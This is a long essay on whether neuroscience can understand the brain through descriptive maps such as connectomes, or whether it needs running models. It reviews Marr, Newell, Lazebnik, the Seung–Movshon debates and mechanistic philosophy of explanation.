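# Can neuroscience understand brain function without building computational models that reproduce its computations?

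## What counts as a map, a model and an understanding of the brain

Neuroscience is the study of what nervous systems consist of, what they do and how they do it. Their main working part is the neuron, a cell that receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals raise the voltage across its membrane enough. The pulse travels along a fibre to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences the next, usually by releasing a chemical. A circuit is a set of neurons whose connections let them do a job together, such as holding the gaze steady while the head turns.

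To learn about these parts, researchers record activity with electrodes that pick up the pulses of single cells, with dyes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active (calcium imaging), or with scanners that follow blood flow through the whole human brain (functional MRI). They also trace wiring under the microscope. The most complete result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or part of one, and the synapses between them. Finally, they study what goes wrong when a part is damaged or removed (a lesion) and infer what that part does.

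All this work yields descriptive maps, which record what parts the brain has, how they connect, when they are active or what fails without them, but not how they produce the result. Researchers disagree about whether such maps can amount to an understanding of the brain. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, hold that "a brain map, at whatever scale, does not reveal the computational mechanism", and that researchers must build models that can perform the brain's tasks. Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, replies that the brain's problems are so hard that it often makes sense to look carefully at the data before attempting a theory. Other researchers put their hopes in very large models fitted to recordings. The parties use "model" and "understand" in several senses, which must be distinguished before anyone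 can weigh these positions.

### Marr's three levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from David Marr, a British neuroscientist whose book *Vision* appeared in 1982, after his death. Marr held that fully understanding any machine that processes information requires answering three kinds of question, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, one asks what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of rules that shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not change the bill, paying for two piles separately comes to the same as paying for them together, and an item bought and then returned costs nothing. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition. This slightly overstates the case, because cubing two prices, adding the cubes and taking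 the cube root also obeys all four rules. One needs a further rule, such as that *n* sweets at a penny each cost *n* pence. With that rule added, someone who has never opened the machine can still work out from the demands of the job what operation it has to carry out.

The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it uses to get from the prices to the total. With Arabic numerals, it can add the rightmost digits first and carry, a procedure that would not work with Roman numerals. The representation also affects which properties of a number are easy to see. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal notation, as powers of two are in binary.

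The implementation level concerns the physical parts. One cash register has wires and transistors and an older one has toothed wheels, but a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as either.

Marr thought that different kinds of evidence bear on different levels. Anatomy and, mostly, recordings from neurons bear on implementation. Experiments on perception bear more directly on the algorithm, because different algorithms fail in different ways at their limits. He cared most about the top level, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", because the shape of a feather makes no sense without aerodynamics.

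Pillow has three objections to this scheme. The first is that it favours the computational level, although people discovered grid cells (neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves about) and made other basic discoveries by looking at data, without a computational theory that predicted them. The second is that it treats the levels as nearly independent, which suits digital computers but perhaps not brains, where the pattern of connections may itself be the procedure. The third is that it is arbitrary, since Marr and Poggio had listed four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), and Tomaso Poggio later arrived at seven. These objections are strong against using the levels as a recipe for research that starts at the top and works down, but much weaker against using them as a checklist of questions to answer. A wiring diagram of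 the cash register shows its physical parts, but a reader still has to find out that the register adds and why a shop would want it to.

### Four things called a model

*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) discusses an older description of neuroscience as "theory-poor but model-rich". The field seems rich in models partly because the word "model" covers at least four different things.

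The loosest kind is a verbal or box-and-arrow account. For the register, it might be three boxes marked "keypad", "adder" and "display" with arrows between them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas regard such accounts as useful but ill-defined sketches of a theory, because they describe information processing without carrying it out. Still, a verbal account can lead to new conclusions. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who supposed that when two connected neurons fire together, the connection between them grows stronger. From this he reasoned, without running a model, that cells active during the same event would bind into a group, and that a fragment of the event could later reactivate the whole group as a form of memory.

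People judge a predictive model by how well it forecasts recordings or behaviour, whether or not its parts correspond to anything in the brain. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) discusses two large ones. One predicts how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to visual stimuli, including in mice that were not in its original training data. The other, Centaur, was trained on hundreds of psychology experiments and predicts a person's next choice in such an experiment.

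In a mechanistic model the parts and their interactions stand for real parts and interactions. One of the simplest describes a neuron that receives no input:

τ dV/dt = −V + E

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, E is the voltage at which the cell rests, and τ is a time constant that depends on how readily the membrane leaks and stores charge. According to the equation, a disturbed cell gradually returns to its resting voltage, with about 37 per cent of the disturbance left after time τ. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse are of the same kind, but add channels that open and close depending on the voltage.

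A task-performing model carries out the function it is meant to explain. Given a photograph of a dog, it has to come up with "dog". A model can predict brain responses without doing this. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe oracle models, which predict how a visual area will respond to a picture once somebody supplies the label "dog". Such a model can predict the area's responses accurately, but it doesn't explain how a brain gets from the light on the retina to the category. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) contrasts artificial neural networks that engineers train to recognise objects, and only then compare with neurons, with networks that they train from the start to reproduce neural recordings, for instance from the retina of a salamander. The first kind perform a task and may also turn out to predict neural responses, while the second kind are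 trained only to predict them.

The same equations can count as more than one kind of model, so Levenstein and colleagues sort models by the question a researcher uses them to answer: what happens (descriptive), how it happens (mechanistic), or why it should happen that way (normative). Hodgkin and Huxley presented their equations as "an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time, but the equations are now the standard mechanistic account of the nerve impulse.

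### Tests of understanding

The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked twelve researchers the title question of *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025). They disagreed about what would count as understanding the brain and when it might happen. Five tests of understanding recur in the literature, and the cash register example shows that a person can pass one and fail another.

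Prediction is the most common criterion. Arjun Bharioke, one of the twelve, would be content if he could look at a group of neurons and their connections and make a good guess at what each would do. A model that reliably predicts a system can also be a means of controlling it, as *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out. But an observer can make correct predictions without knowing how a system works. If a shop sells everything for a pound, someone who counts the items in each basket will predict every total correctly without knowing that the register adds prices. Counting will fail once the shop stocks something at two pounds. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a model may predict well because it has found the causal structure, found a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or exploited an accident of its training data, and tests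 on more data of the same kind may not tell these apart.

In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed repair as a test of understanding when he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. But a technician can fix a cash register by swapping circuit boards until it works, without understanding how the boards work. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, similarly argues that people who edit genomes can alter an organism without understanding it very deeply.

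A stricter standard is replacement, which Jonas and Kording (2017) describe in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* as knowing a region's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace the region. An engineer could meet this standard for the register's adder with a chip that converts each price to binary, adds, and converts back. The register would give the same totals as before. The engineer would know exactly what the old adder computed but could still be wrong about how it worked.

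Another possible test of understanding the brain is whether we can build a working copy of it. Neuroscientists often quote a sentence that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard when he died: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." But there are two very different ways to copy something like a cash register. A factory could reproduce it wire by wire without anyone there knowing that it adds. Or a programmer could write a phone app that totals prices perfectly but has nothing in common with the register's insides. Bharioke said that a replica alone would not satisfy him, perhaps because people could build one, as in the factory, without knowing what it computes.

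The last test is whether one can explain the system in terms that a person can reason with. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding a domain as having a mental model that is sensitive to its structure and helps to predict and compress the data. Compression here means that the model is short and leaves little about the data to be specified. The rules of addition, for example, are shorter than a drawer full of old receipts, and they give the total of any bill, including those not in the drawer. For similar reasons, *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) describes a small circuit model of decision-making as valuable even where a large opaque model might predict the same outcomes more accurately. With the small model, a researcher can ask what happens to the decision when inhibition weakens or noise grows. Someone can also pass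 this test while failing another, as when a schoolteacher can explain carrying to a class but can't repair the till.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) describes a network that can learn to recognise objects and is defined in fewer than a hundred lines of code. After training, its makers have all of its millions of connection strengths, can inspect any of its activity, and can copy it at will. Yet they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to those numbers. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the task itself makes the network hard to explain. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and recognising objects may be more like Go. Researchers have made some headway since 2019, and Serre and Pavlick cite work that traces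 the steps by which trained networks do arithmetic or recall facts. That work still assumes a difference between having a working copy of a network and understanding it, since the researchers had copies all along and still had something to find out.

### Three claims

The question whether neuroscience can do without working models runs together three claims:

1. Descriptive maps are not sufficient for understanding.
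2. A running model is necessary for understanding.
3. A model that reproduces the function is sufficient for understanding.

Anyone who thinks understanding requires a running model must also think that a descriptive map is not enough by itself. But someone can think maps are not enough without thinking that the missing thing is a program. Hebb's reasoning about memory and Marr's rules for a fair bill both add what a map lacks, and neither has to run. Someone can also think that a running model is necessary but not sufficient. Read strictly, Feynman's sentence implies only that whoever understands a thing can create it, not that whoever has created it understands it. Marr firmly rejected the idea that a running model is sufficient. He complained that researchers in artificial intelligence had for too long treated a program that carried out a task as a theory of that task, when often the only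 way to learn whether the program would handle a new case was to run it.

Which claims are true also depends on the test for understanding. If understanding means being able to build a working copy, the second and third are true almost by definition, and no experiment could bear on them. If it means being able to predict, a map can sometimes be enough. A neurologist who knows which abilities patients have lost after damage to an area can often predict what the next patient with that damage will lose. If it means explaining in terms a person can reason with, the telephone app is already evidence against sufficiency, at least as an account of the register.

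The disagreement over whether a map is enough for understanding is partly about how much knowledge a reader may bring to it. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells Lazebnik's story and remarks that an engineer who has traced a radio's components and drawn the circuit diagram has understood the radio and could reproduce what it does. But the engineer already knows what resistors and transistors do and what radios are for. Jonas and Kording, who tried neuroscience's methods on a video-game processor, note that nobody yet has techniques for recovering the corresponding facts about each neuron along with its wiring.

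### Two meanings of "data-driven"

"Data-driven" has two meanings, so it is misleading to present the whole dispute as one between theory-driven and data-driven research, as people often do. The term can mean recording, tracing and classifying before committing to a theory, which is the sense in which Pillow credits data-driven work with the discovery of grid cells. It can also mean fitting a large statistical model to a large set of measurements, as in the "data-driven models of primary visual cortex" that Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues wrote about in 2020. *Resources and applications of public biomedical data*, a guide to medical databases, includes both in a single definition, listing the discovery of patterns and the construction of predictive models among the uses of data-driven research.

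The two camps can take opposite sides on the three claims. A researcher who wants description first may think it premature to build any model of the whole system. One who fits a network to recordings from thousands of neurons has built a running model, which technically satisfies the second claim, though the network may not perform any task that an animal performs and its parts may not correspond to anything in the animal's brain. In practice the camps also borrow each other's tools. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), a competition to predict brain responses to films, warns that better prediction does not necessarily bring better explanation. But it recommends fitted models as an easy way to simulate responses to any number of stimuli, so that researchers can search those responses for new effects and then check the effects in living brains. The mouse model that Serre and Pavlick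 discuss also turned out to contain information about the types, shapes and connections of the neurons whose activity it predicts, which is the kind of information a descriptive map records.

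## The arguments for building working models and for describing first

Many of the best-known arguments for building models are about machines. Someone who understands a radio or a computer imagines biologists or psychologists trying and failing to work out how it works with their usual methods. Those who would rather describe the brain first use other comparisons, chiefly with the human genome and New York City. Most of the arguments for models support only the claim that descriptive maps are not sufficient for understanding, which leading mapmakers accept. The remaining questions are whether a running model is necessary and whether anyone can build a good one before the maps exist.

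### Taking parts out of a radio

Richard Gregory (1923–2010), a British psychologist who worked on perception, thought that knowing something about gadgets helped greatly in thinking about the brain. He made an argument about radios in his 1961 chapter *The brain as an engineering problem*, and later returned to it in an interview for Web of Stories, a collection of recorded reminiscences.

If someone removes a component from a radio, the radio may start to howl. It does not follow that the component was there to suppress howling. The radio is now a different machine, in which each of the remaining parts works differently because its surroundings have changed, and the howl is something that this new machine does. Gregory thought that many neurologists made the corresponding mistake. They saw a symptom after the loss of some part of the brain and concluded that the part had been preventing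 the symptom. His argument runs as follows:

1. When the parts of a system interact, removing one of them changes how the others work.
2. What the system does after a removal is therefore the behaviour of a changed system, and may have little to do with the missing part's old job.
3. The parts of the brain interact.
4. So nobody can deduce what a part of the brain does simply from what happens without it.

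Gregory granted that it was broadly correct to place vision in one part of the brain and memory in another, but he objected to inferring from these rough locations what each part does. He saw the same difficulty with brain scans, because a researcher who sees a region become more active still has to relate that activity to what the rest of the brain is doing.

The argument supports the claim that maps are not sufficient, at least when they show only the effects of damage or which regions become active, but it doesn't support the further claim that a running model is necessary. Someone who had the radio's wiring diagram and knew what the parts did might well work out on paper why the radio howls.

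### Findings that do not add up

Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who also studied human thinking, had a different complaint. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he commented on a set of experimental psychology papers. He thought they were excellent but worried that they would not add up. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and then studied in bursts of experiments. He also listed 24 either-or questions around which they organised their work, such as whether the mind processes items one at a time or in parallel. He asked whether psychology would be a mature science after another thirty years had brought another hundred phenomena and another forty such questions.

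Newell doubted it, because the questions never seemed to get settled. For example, people who hear a different series of items in each ear at the same time find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then all those from the other than to report them in pairs. In 1958, Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch from one channel to the other. Hundreds of papers followed. While Newell was preparing his comments, the journal *Science* published another explanation, based on how long each item has to stay in memory, and he was confident that it would not settle the matter either.

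His diagnosis was that experimenters did not know how their subjects were doing the task:

1. A person can carry out the same task by very different methods.
2. An experiment on one component of the task, such as how fast a memory fades, leaves the overall method open.
3. As long as the method is open, a critic can explain the result by supposing that people used some other method.
4. So such results will not settle the larger questions unless researchers also pin down the whole method.

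A program cannot perform a task until the programmer has specified every operation and the conditions that trigger it. Newell called the arrangement of those conditions the control structure. Someone who knows only that a programming language can add, compare and store numbers cannot predict what a program in that language will do, and Newell thought psychologists who had identified a few mental operations were in much the same position. Two of his colleagues had explained how chess masters perceive a board, but he told them they had not yet explained why masters play better. To do that, someone would have to write a program based on their principles and see whether it played as they said it would.

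Newell suggested several remedies, which researchers could combine. They could build complete models that carry out the experimental task, aim a whole series of studies at one complicated activity, such as chess, or write a single program that does many small tasks, perhaps all the items of a standard intelligence test. He admired a 1969 thesis by Donald Dansereau on how people work out sums like 17 × 638 in their heads. Dansereau's model had half a dozen or more adjustable quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number in and out of memory. He measured these in separate small experiments instead of tuning them until the model matched people's timings, so whether it matched was evidence about the model.

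This is an argument that piecemeal findings are not sufficient and that a running model is the most promising remedy. Newell did not say it was the only one, and he hoped that the number of known phenomena would double in ten years. His argument also applies less directly to neuroscience than to psychology. Psychologists had to infer a subject's method from answers and reaction times, whereas neuroscientists may be able to record some of the intermediate steps. But that helps only if they can tell which recorded signals are steps in the method.

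### An engineer's language

Yuri Lazebnik's question about repairing a radio, which supplied one of the tests of understanding, came from a similar disappointment in molecular biology. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) recalls a senior colleague's warning that every such field reaches a stage at which "the more facts we learn the less we understand". By then biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers on apoptosis a year. A schoolteacher had advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to fix a broken transistor radio.

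The biologists buy a large supply of working radios, open them, sort about a hundred components by shape and colour, and then remove the components one at a time. A lucky researcher finds that removing a certain wire stops the music. The wire leads to the extendable aerial, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead of the aerial, and the two camps quarrel until somebody discovers the switch that selects between the aerial and the graphite object. By then the biologists have catalogued every part, every connection and the result of every removal.

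Their catalogue will sometimes be enough to repair a radio. If one component has burnt out, it looks black and smells of burnt paint, and they can replace it. But the radio also has tunable components, and when several of these are out of adjustment, all the parts and connections still look normal.

Lazebnik argues that an engineer could repair a broken radio because engineers have a formal language for describing circuits. Their diagrams follow fixed rules and give the important quantity for each component, such as the capacitance of a capacitor, while leaving out details such as its colour. Another engineer can recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar circuit and calculate what the circuit will do. Biologists can't make such calculations from their usual diagrams, which show a protein of interest in the middle and arrows pointing both ways. Lazebnik concludes that biologists need a formal,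 quantitative description too, because a system's behaviour can depend on settings that a catalogue of parts leaves out, and only such a description captures them in a usable way. It would also help biologists decide what to measure. When biochemists found a gap between measured and calculated reaction rates, they knew something was missing and went on to discover new enzymes.

So an unquantified map is not sufficient. Lazebnik wants to add a notation, which is less than a running model, since a radio's circuit diagram does not play music. But he also gives a reason to go further, which is that people can keep track of only so many variables, and past some number of components they need formal tools or a genius. This is a reason to use computers, and a stronger one for larger systems.

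### Whether understanding requires building

Feynman's "What I cannot create, I do not understand" makes being able to build something a condition of understanding it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas supply the premise that if researchers fully understood how some piece of information processing worked, they should be able to engineer it. It follows that if they cannot engineer it, they do not yet fully understand it. The inference is valid, but the premise needs qualifying. Astrophysicists understand fairly well why stars shine, though none of them can make a star. They can write down equations for a star's interior and compute how it will age. For the maxim to be plausible, "create" has to mean something like stating the mechanism so completely that a machine could run the statement. A person might be able to do that without ever doing it, so the maxim does not by itself make building models necessary.

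Kriegeskorte and Douglas do think it necessary, and they say so in their first sentence. They build on Newell, and their reasoning comes to this:

1. The brain performs a task such as recognising a face through the interaction of many components.
2. With components that interact in this way, only a simulation can reveal what they do together.
3. To explain how the brain performs the task, one has to show that the proposed components would together perform it.
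4. So researchers must build models that perform the task, and then test them against recordings and behaviour.

The argument depends on the second premise, which is false of simple systems, because a person can often work out their consequences by hand. Kriegeskorte and Douglas would answer that cognition is not simple, because it draws on a great deal of knowledge about the world, and a model needs many adjustable quantities to store that knowledge. They offer face perception as an example of mapping's achievements and limits. Brain scans revealed regions in people that respond to faces, a finding that other laboratories have thoroughly replicated. Scans of monkeys revealed similar regions, and electrode recordings then showed dense clusters of face-selective neurons there. Neurons in the region furthest forward respond to individual faces across different viewing angles. Yet in 2018 there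 was still no definitive model of how a brain recognises a face.

They make the same point about decoders, programs that work out from a person's brain activity what the person is looking at. A decoder shows that a region contains the information, but not how the brain got it there. Maps are still useful in this scheme, because the brain's layout limits which theories of it are plausible. Long connections take space, energy and time, so regions that exchange a lot of information are likely to lie close together. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also don't treat performance as sufficient. In their usage, calling something a model of the brain's computation does not imply that it is plausible, and researchers make progress by rejecting such models on the evidence.

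Brown reaches a milder conclusion through a story in which neuroscientists come across a computer and try to find out how it works. One puts an EEG cap, which measures voltages from outside, on the motherboard and finds more activity near the disk controller whenever the computer uses its disk. Others photograph the heat from each part, find that the processor grows warm during word processing, games and almost everything else, and declare it a hub in a network. They then compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault from a weakened correlation between processor and controller. A physiologist lowers an electrode into the processor and finds a spot that responds weakly to certain numbers. The spot carries a single binary digit of a number in the arithmetic unit, but the physiologist concludes that it is a "number representation area".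 Finally, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and shows that those with no picture all have damage to the video card.

All these findings are true, and some are useful. The diagnosis of broken controllers would pass a test of prediction. But each finding shows that a part is active during some job or that the job fails without it, and no number of such findings explains how the parts do the job. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs a shared mechanistic framework, as electronics has circuit theory. Individual models already existed, but they formed a patchwork with large gaps, and too few experimenters knew what the models assumed. He wants every neuroscientist to be able to read models, but not necessarily to build them.

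The tale supports the claim that maps are not sufficient and recommends models for the field as a whole. It is weak as evidence because Brown decides what the neuroscientists in it fail to work out, and only Brown keeps them from working together. Jonas and Kording's later study mattered because it applied such methods to a real processor design, where they could not choose the result.

### The case for description

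In *The Human Connectome*, Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) argue that understanding how a network functions requires knowing its elements and how they connect, a premise few model-builders would deny. At the time, nobody had this information for the human brain, and researchers filled the gaps with guesses based on monkey brains. Sporns and colleagues therefore argued that neuroscience needed a map of the human brain's connections.

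Sporns and colleagues described the map as a table with a row and a column for every element. With *N* elements there are *N*² − *N* possible one-way connections, or 89,700 in a nervous system of 300 neurons. The mapper enters 0 for a connection known to be absent and 1 for one known to be present, then adds whatever else is known about it, such as its strength, whether it excites or inhibits, and how long a signal takes to cross. A table for every neuron in a human brain would include about 10¹⁵ connections, which they judged impossible to record in the near future and perhaps unnecessary. They proposed starting with about 10,000 to 100,000 small patches of tissue visible in a brain scanner. This first draft would have been much coarser than the neuron-by-neuron maps that most researchers now mean by "connectome".

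Sporns and colleagues emphasised that the relation between structure and function is "not directly evident" from such a table, because the same network can support many different states depending on sensory input, current brain activity and past learning. They expected modellers to use the table as the structural basis for large simulations and as a benchmark for comparing smaller ones. On this view, a map is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas could agree with that while still insisting on models.

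Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard neuroscientist, defends description in stronger terms. His laboratory cuts brain tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick, photographs them with an electron microscope and traces every neuron from slice to slice. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* (2021), the neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts asked him whether a complete connectome would bring a full understanding of the brain. Lichtman replied that the word "understanding" would have to change. People usually mean that they can hold an idea in their heads and explain it in words, he said, but words come one after another, while millions of things happen in a brain at once. He compared the brain to New York City, where a person can never say "I now get New York City" even though nobody withholds the facts about it.

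He would be satisfied with describing the brain, and he doesn't consider that second-rate science. Astronomers use the Hubble telescope to describe what is there, as biologists do with genomics, and scientists then form hypotheses about what they find. Biologists who start from a hypothesis tend to become attached to it and distort the facts to fit. His medical argument is that schizophrenia and many other disorders have no known mark in the brain's tissue, so if the trouble lies in the wiring, somebody has to look at the wiring to find it. This seems to be his best argument, because it concerns discoveries that no one can predict, and a model can include a fault only after someone has thought of it.

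The comparison with New York is a weaker argument. No one understands the whole city, but many people understand parts of it. A water engineer can explain how water reaches the upper floors, and a traffic planner can predict what will happen if a bridge closes. Neuroscientists also usually ask about particular functions, such as how the brain keeps the gaze steady or recognises a face, and one person may be able to understand the answers.

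Lichtman also argues, against the model-builders, that a model can reproduce the brain's function without giving us an understanding of it. He told Nautilus that if engineers built a network with the same wiring diagram as a human brain, they would understand it no better than they understand deep learning. He thinks such a model would be no easier to grasp than the map. Elsewhere he comes closer to those who fit large models to recordings. He says that the best way to make money on the stock market is probably to learn how to use the data, and that this may have nothing to do with economics.

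Guitchounts was uneasy about this because any description leaves things out, and knowing which details matter already takes some understanding. He had recorded 48 terabytes of data from rats' brains and spent a year deciding which questions to try to answer with it.

### Seung, Movshon and the connectome

The two sides met in public on 2 April 2012, when Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, and Anthony Movshon, of New York University, held a debate at Columbia University. They debated whether the brain's wiring makes us who we are, as the science writer Carl Zimmer put the question in his announcement, *The Great Brain Debate* (2012). Seung had argued in a book that it does, but according to NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), he set the tone of the debate by pulling back from his larger claims.

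Hutton's recap *Brain Brawl*, which Seung's own mapping project republished, gives both positions. It reports Seung's complaint that the need to publish the next paper and win the next grant keeps laboratories looking at small pieces of the brain. Seung thought a map of every connection would show them the whole system. It might also reveal the physical traces of memories and the wiring faults, which he called "connectopathies", behind autism and schizophrenia. Newell's complaint was much like Seung's, but he wanted one program, rather than a map, that would force scattered results to fit together. Seung hoped to see a cubic millimetre of mouse brain mapped in his lifetime, and a consortium including his laboratory has since done this.

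Movshon said that he had nothing against acquiring information but did not think the connectome was the way to do it. He objected to its scale, because a connectome records the particular cells of one animal, while the large questions are about patterns of wiring and activity that individuals share. He also objected that even with a complete map of the connections, nobody knew how to get from them to a memory or a perception. Molecular switches inside neurons and at synapses may also help maintain a memory, and a wiring map would not show them.

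When a moderator asked how he would understand the brain instead, Movshon called neuroscience a cottage industry and said it should stay one. Many laboratories would each study a part, and agreement about the whole would gradually emerge. This is very close to the practice that Newell doubted would ever add up to an understanding of the whole. So opposing large maps does not necessarily mean favoring large models. Hutton describes Movshon as suspicious of grandeur in general, including the Blue Brain Project, whose leader had said in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain within ten years.

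### How much detail to record

The fullest attack on mapping the brain without a question in mind is Gomez-Marin's *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021). He was answering *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), a commentary by Larry Abbott, Lichtman and many others in favour of mapping every synapse in a mouse's brain. To convey the size of the job, Abbott and his colleagues wrote that if the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* were as wide as an airline seat, the mouse's would stretch from Boston to Lisbon. Gomez-Marin replies that one could photograph every inch of the way to Lisbon and still not know whether the traveller was going to a wedding or a funeral.

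His main argument is that a map of synapses is "horizontal", relating things at the same level, whereas a claim about how a brain produces behaviour is "vertical", relating one level to another. No number of horizontal facts adds up to a vertical one. The same circuit can serve different functions and different circuits can serve the same function, so the wiring does not determine what the animal does. Behaviour also depends on chemicals that alter how readily neurons fire, and on the animal's body and surroundings. He thinks that researchers had learned virtually nothing about why the worm behaves as it does from decades of having its connectome, although it helped them design and interpret experiments. He concludes that a connectome is not sufficient to explain cognition and probably not even necessary. He allows that connectomes can be very useful for explaining simple patterns of movement,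 and says that he has nothing against detailed mapping as such.

He suspects the mapmakers reason that, since nobody knows which details matter, all of them do. Other sciences do not work that way. Cosmologists do not try to measure the position and momentum of every atom in the galaxy, and meteorologists do not track every raindrop. Gomez-Marin adds that money and talent spent on one enormous project are not available for others, and he objects to the argument that the only way to learn whether a connectome is needed is to produce one.

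Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute had given the mapmakers' answer five years earlier, in a debate with Movshon in New York. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Watch the Great Debate on Connectomics* (2016) gives the highlights in short posts from the audience and organisers. Movshon said that nobody needs to know the exact vibration of every bow on every string to understand Beethoven. Helmstaedter asked how he knew which level of detail was right for a brain. He said that nobody knows yet, so it is better to measure than to assume.

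Helmstaedter's reply is stronger than it looks, because meteorologists and musicians already know what they can leave out. Meteorologists can ignore single raindrops because they have a physical theory based mainly on temperature, pressure and humidity, and musicians can ignore the bows because they have the score. Neuroscientists do not yet know the right level of description for most of the brain. But the reply does not justify measuring everything, and nobody does. Lichtman's electron microscope reveals connections but not the electrical activity that passed along them. Sporns and colleagues listed what their connectome would leave out, including the shapes of neurons, the brain's non-neuronal cells and the effects of hormones. A mapmaker who records synapses and leaves out hormones is relying on a theory that synapses matter more. It may be a good theory, but Guitchounts was right that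 description does not come before all theory. Description can still come before any running model, because researchers can believe that synapses matter without having a program that does what a circuit does.

*The Mind of a Mouse* also argues for mapping on the grounds that large projects in genomics and astronomy have been influential because researchers keep bringing new questions to the same data. Gomez-Marin quotes this argument in order to dispute it. The genome project is a fair precedent, but both sides can use it. Sporns and colleagues observe that most of the people who began it did not foresee how hard it would be to get from the sequence to the working organism. Gomez-Marin recalls that its advocates promised revolutionary understanding and medical miracles. If the precedent holds, a mapmaker can reasonably promise a tool that many laboratories will use for decades, but there is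 much less reason to promise an explanation of the mind.

### Radios, computers and brains

People built radios and computers for a purpose, whereas brains evolved, so an argument from these machines to brains may fail. How much this matters depends on what the argument is meant to prove. Gregory needed only to show that an inference is invalid, and the howling radio is a sufficient counterexample even if brains are nothing like radios. Showing that the inference usually misleads neuroscientists would require evidence about brains.

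Lazebnik claims, more ambitiously, that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one. This is reasonable if the complicated system is harder in the same respects, but a computer may be harder than a brain in one respect. The same processor runs every program, so a researcher looking for the part that is active during word processing will find the part that is active during everything, as Brown's neuroscientists did. Some brain regions have more consistent functions. Face regions, for example, are found in the brains of different people, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain why regions that work together should lie near each other. A map of activity may therefore be more informative about a brain than about a computer. Brown himself says that the moral of his tale is not that the brain is a computer.

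The engineer's success may not carry over either. Circuit notation works well because people build radios from the parts it describes, and each part behaves nearly as labelled. Evolution keeps whatever works, and a neuron may have several jobs and properties that no standard symbol covers. Lazebnik answers those who think living things too special for engineering by recalling that two hundred years ago many people believed only a vital force could produce the chemicals of life, until a chemist made urea from inorganic materials. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks cells are beyond formal description, but it does not show that the description will be short or divide into neat units like amplifiers.

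The radio story also supports mapping more than people who retell it usually notice. Lazebnik's engineer works from a circuit diagram, which is a map of parts and connections with a quantity for each part. Lazebnik admits in the caption to one of his drawings that his own radio is still broken partly because its diagram is missing. Even an engineer with a complete theory of resistors would struggle to fix a radio without its diagram. The table that Sporns and colleagues proposed, with a strength, a sign and a delay for each connection, would already resemble a circuit diagram to a reader who also knew what each kind of neuron does.

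Understanding a system might not always require running a model of it. A trained repairman can work out on paper how a radio with a hundred components behaves. But Lazebnik mentions that engineers design and test aircraft entirely in computer simulations, because no one can work out by hand how so many parts will behave together. If brain circuits differ in the same way, a running model could be necessary for understanding the visual cortex but not for understanding a reflex that passes through a few neurons.

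## What philosophers say a model must do to explain

The most widely held view in the philosophy of neuroscience is that a diagram, an equation or a program must describe a mechanism to explain something. Someone who can follow a diagram of a reflex from the sense organ to the muscle is likely to feel that it explains the reflex, but on this view the feeling is justified only if the diagram describes a mechanism.

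### Mechanisms

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave this answer its best-known form in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, similarly define a mechanism by its parts, their operations and their organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), this approach explains what a whole system does by showing how the organised activities of its components produce it.

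The knee-jerk reflex is a simple case. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the muscle at the front of the thigh stretches. Sensory neurons in the muscle fire, and in the spinal cord they excite the motor neurons that make the same muscle contract. They also excite small neurons that inhibit the motor neurons for the muscle at the back of the thigh, so that muscle does not resist and the leg kicks. A connectome of that part of the spinal cord would contain all these neurons and synapses, but a reader who did not know which neurons excite and which inhibit could not tell whether the leg would kick. Similarly, Darden argues in *Mechanisms and Models* (2008) that a stopped clock is still a machine but not a mechanism, because mechanisms are active.

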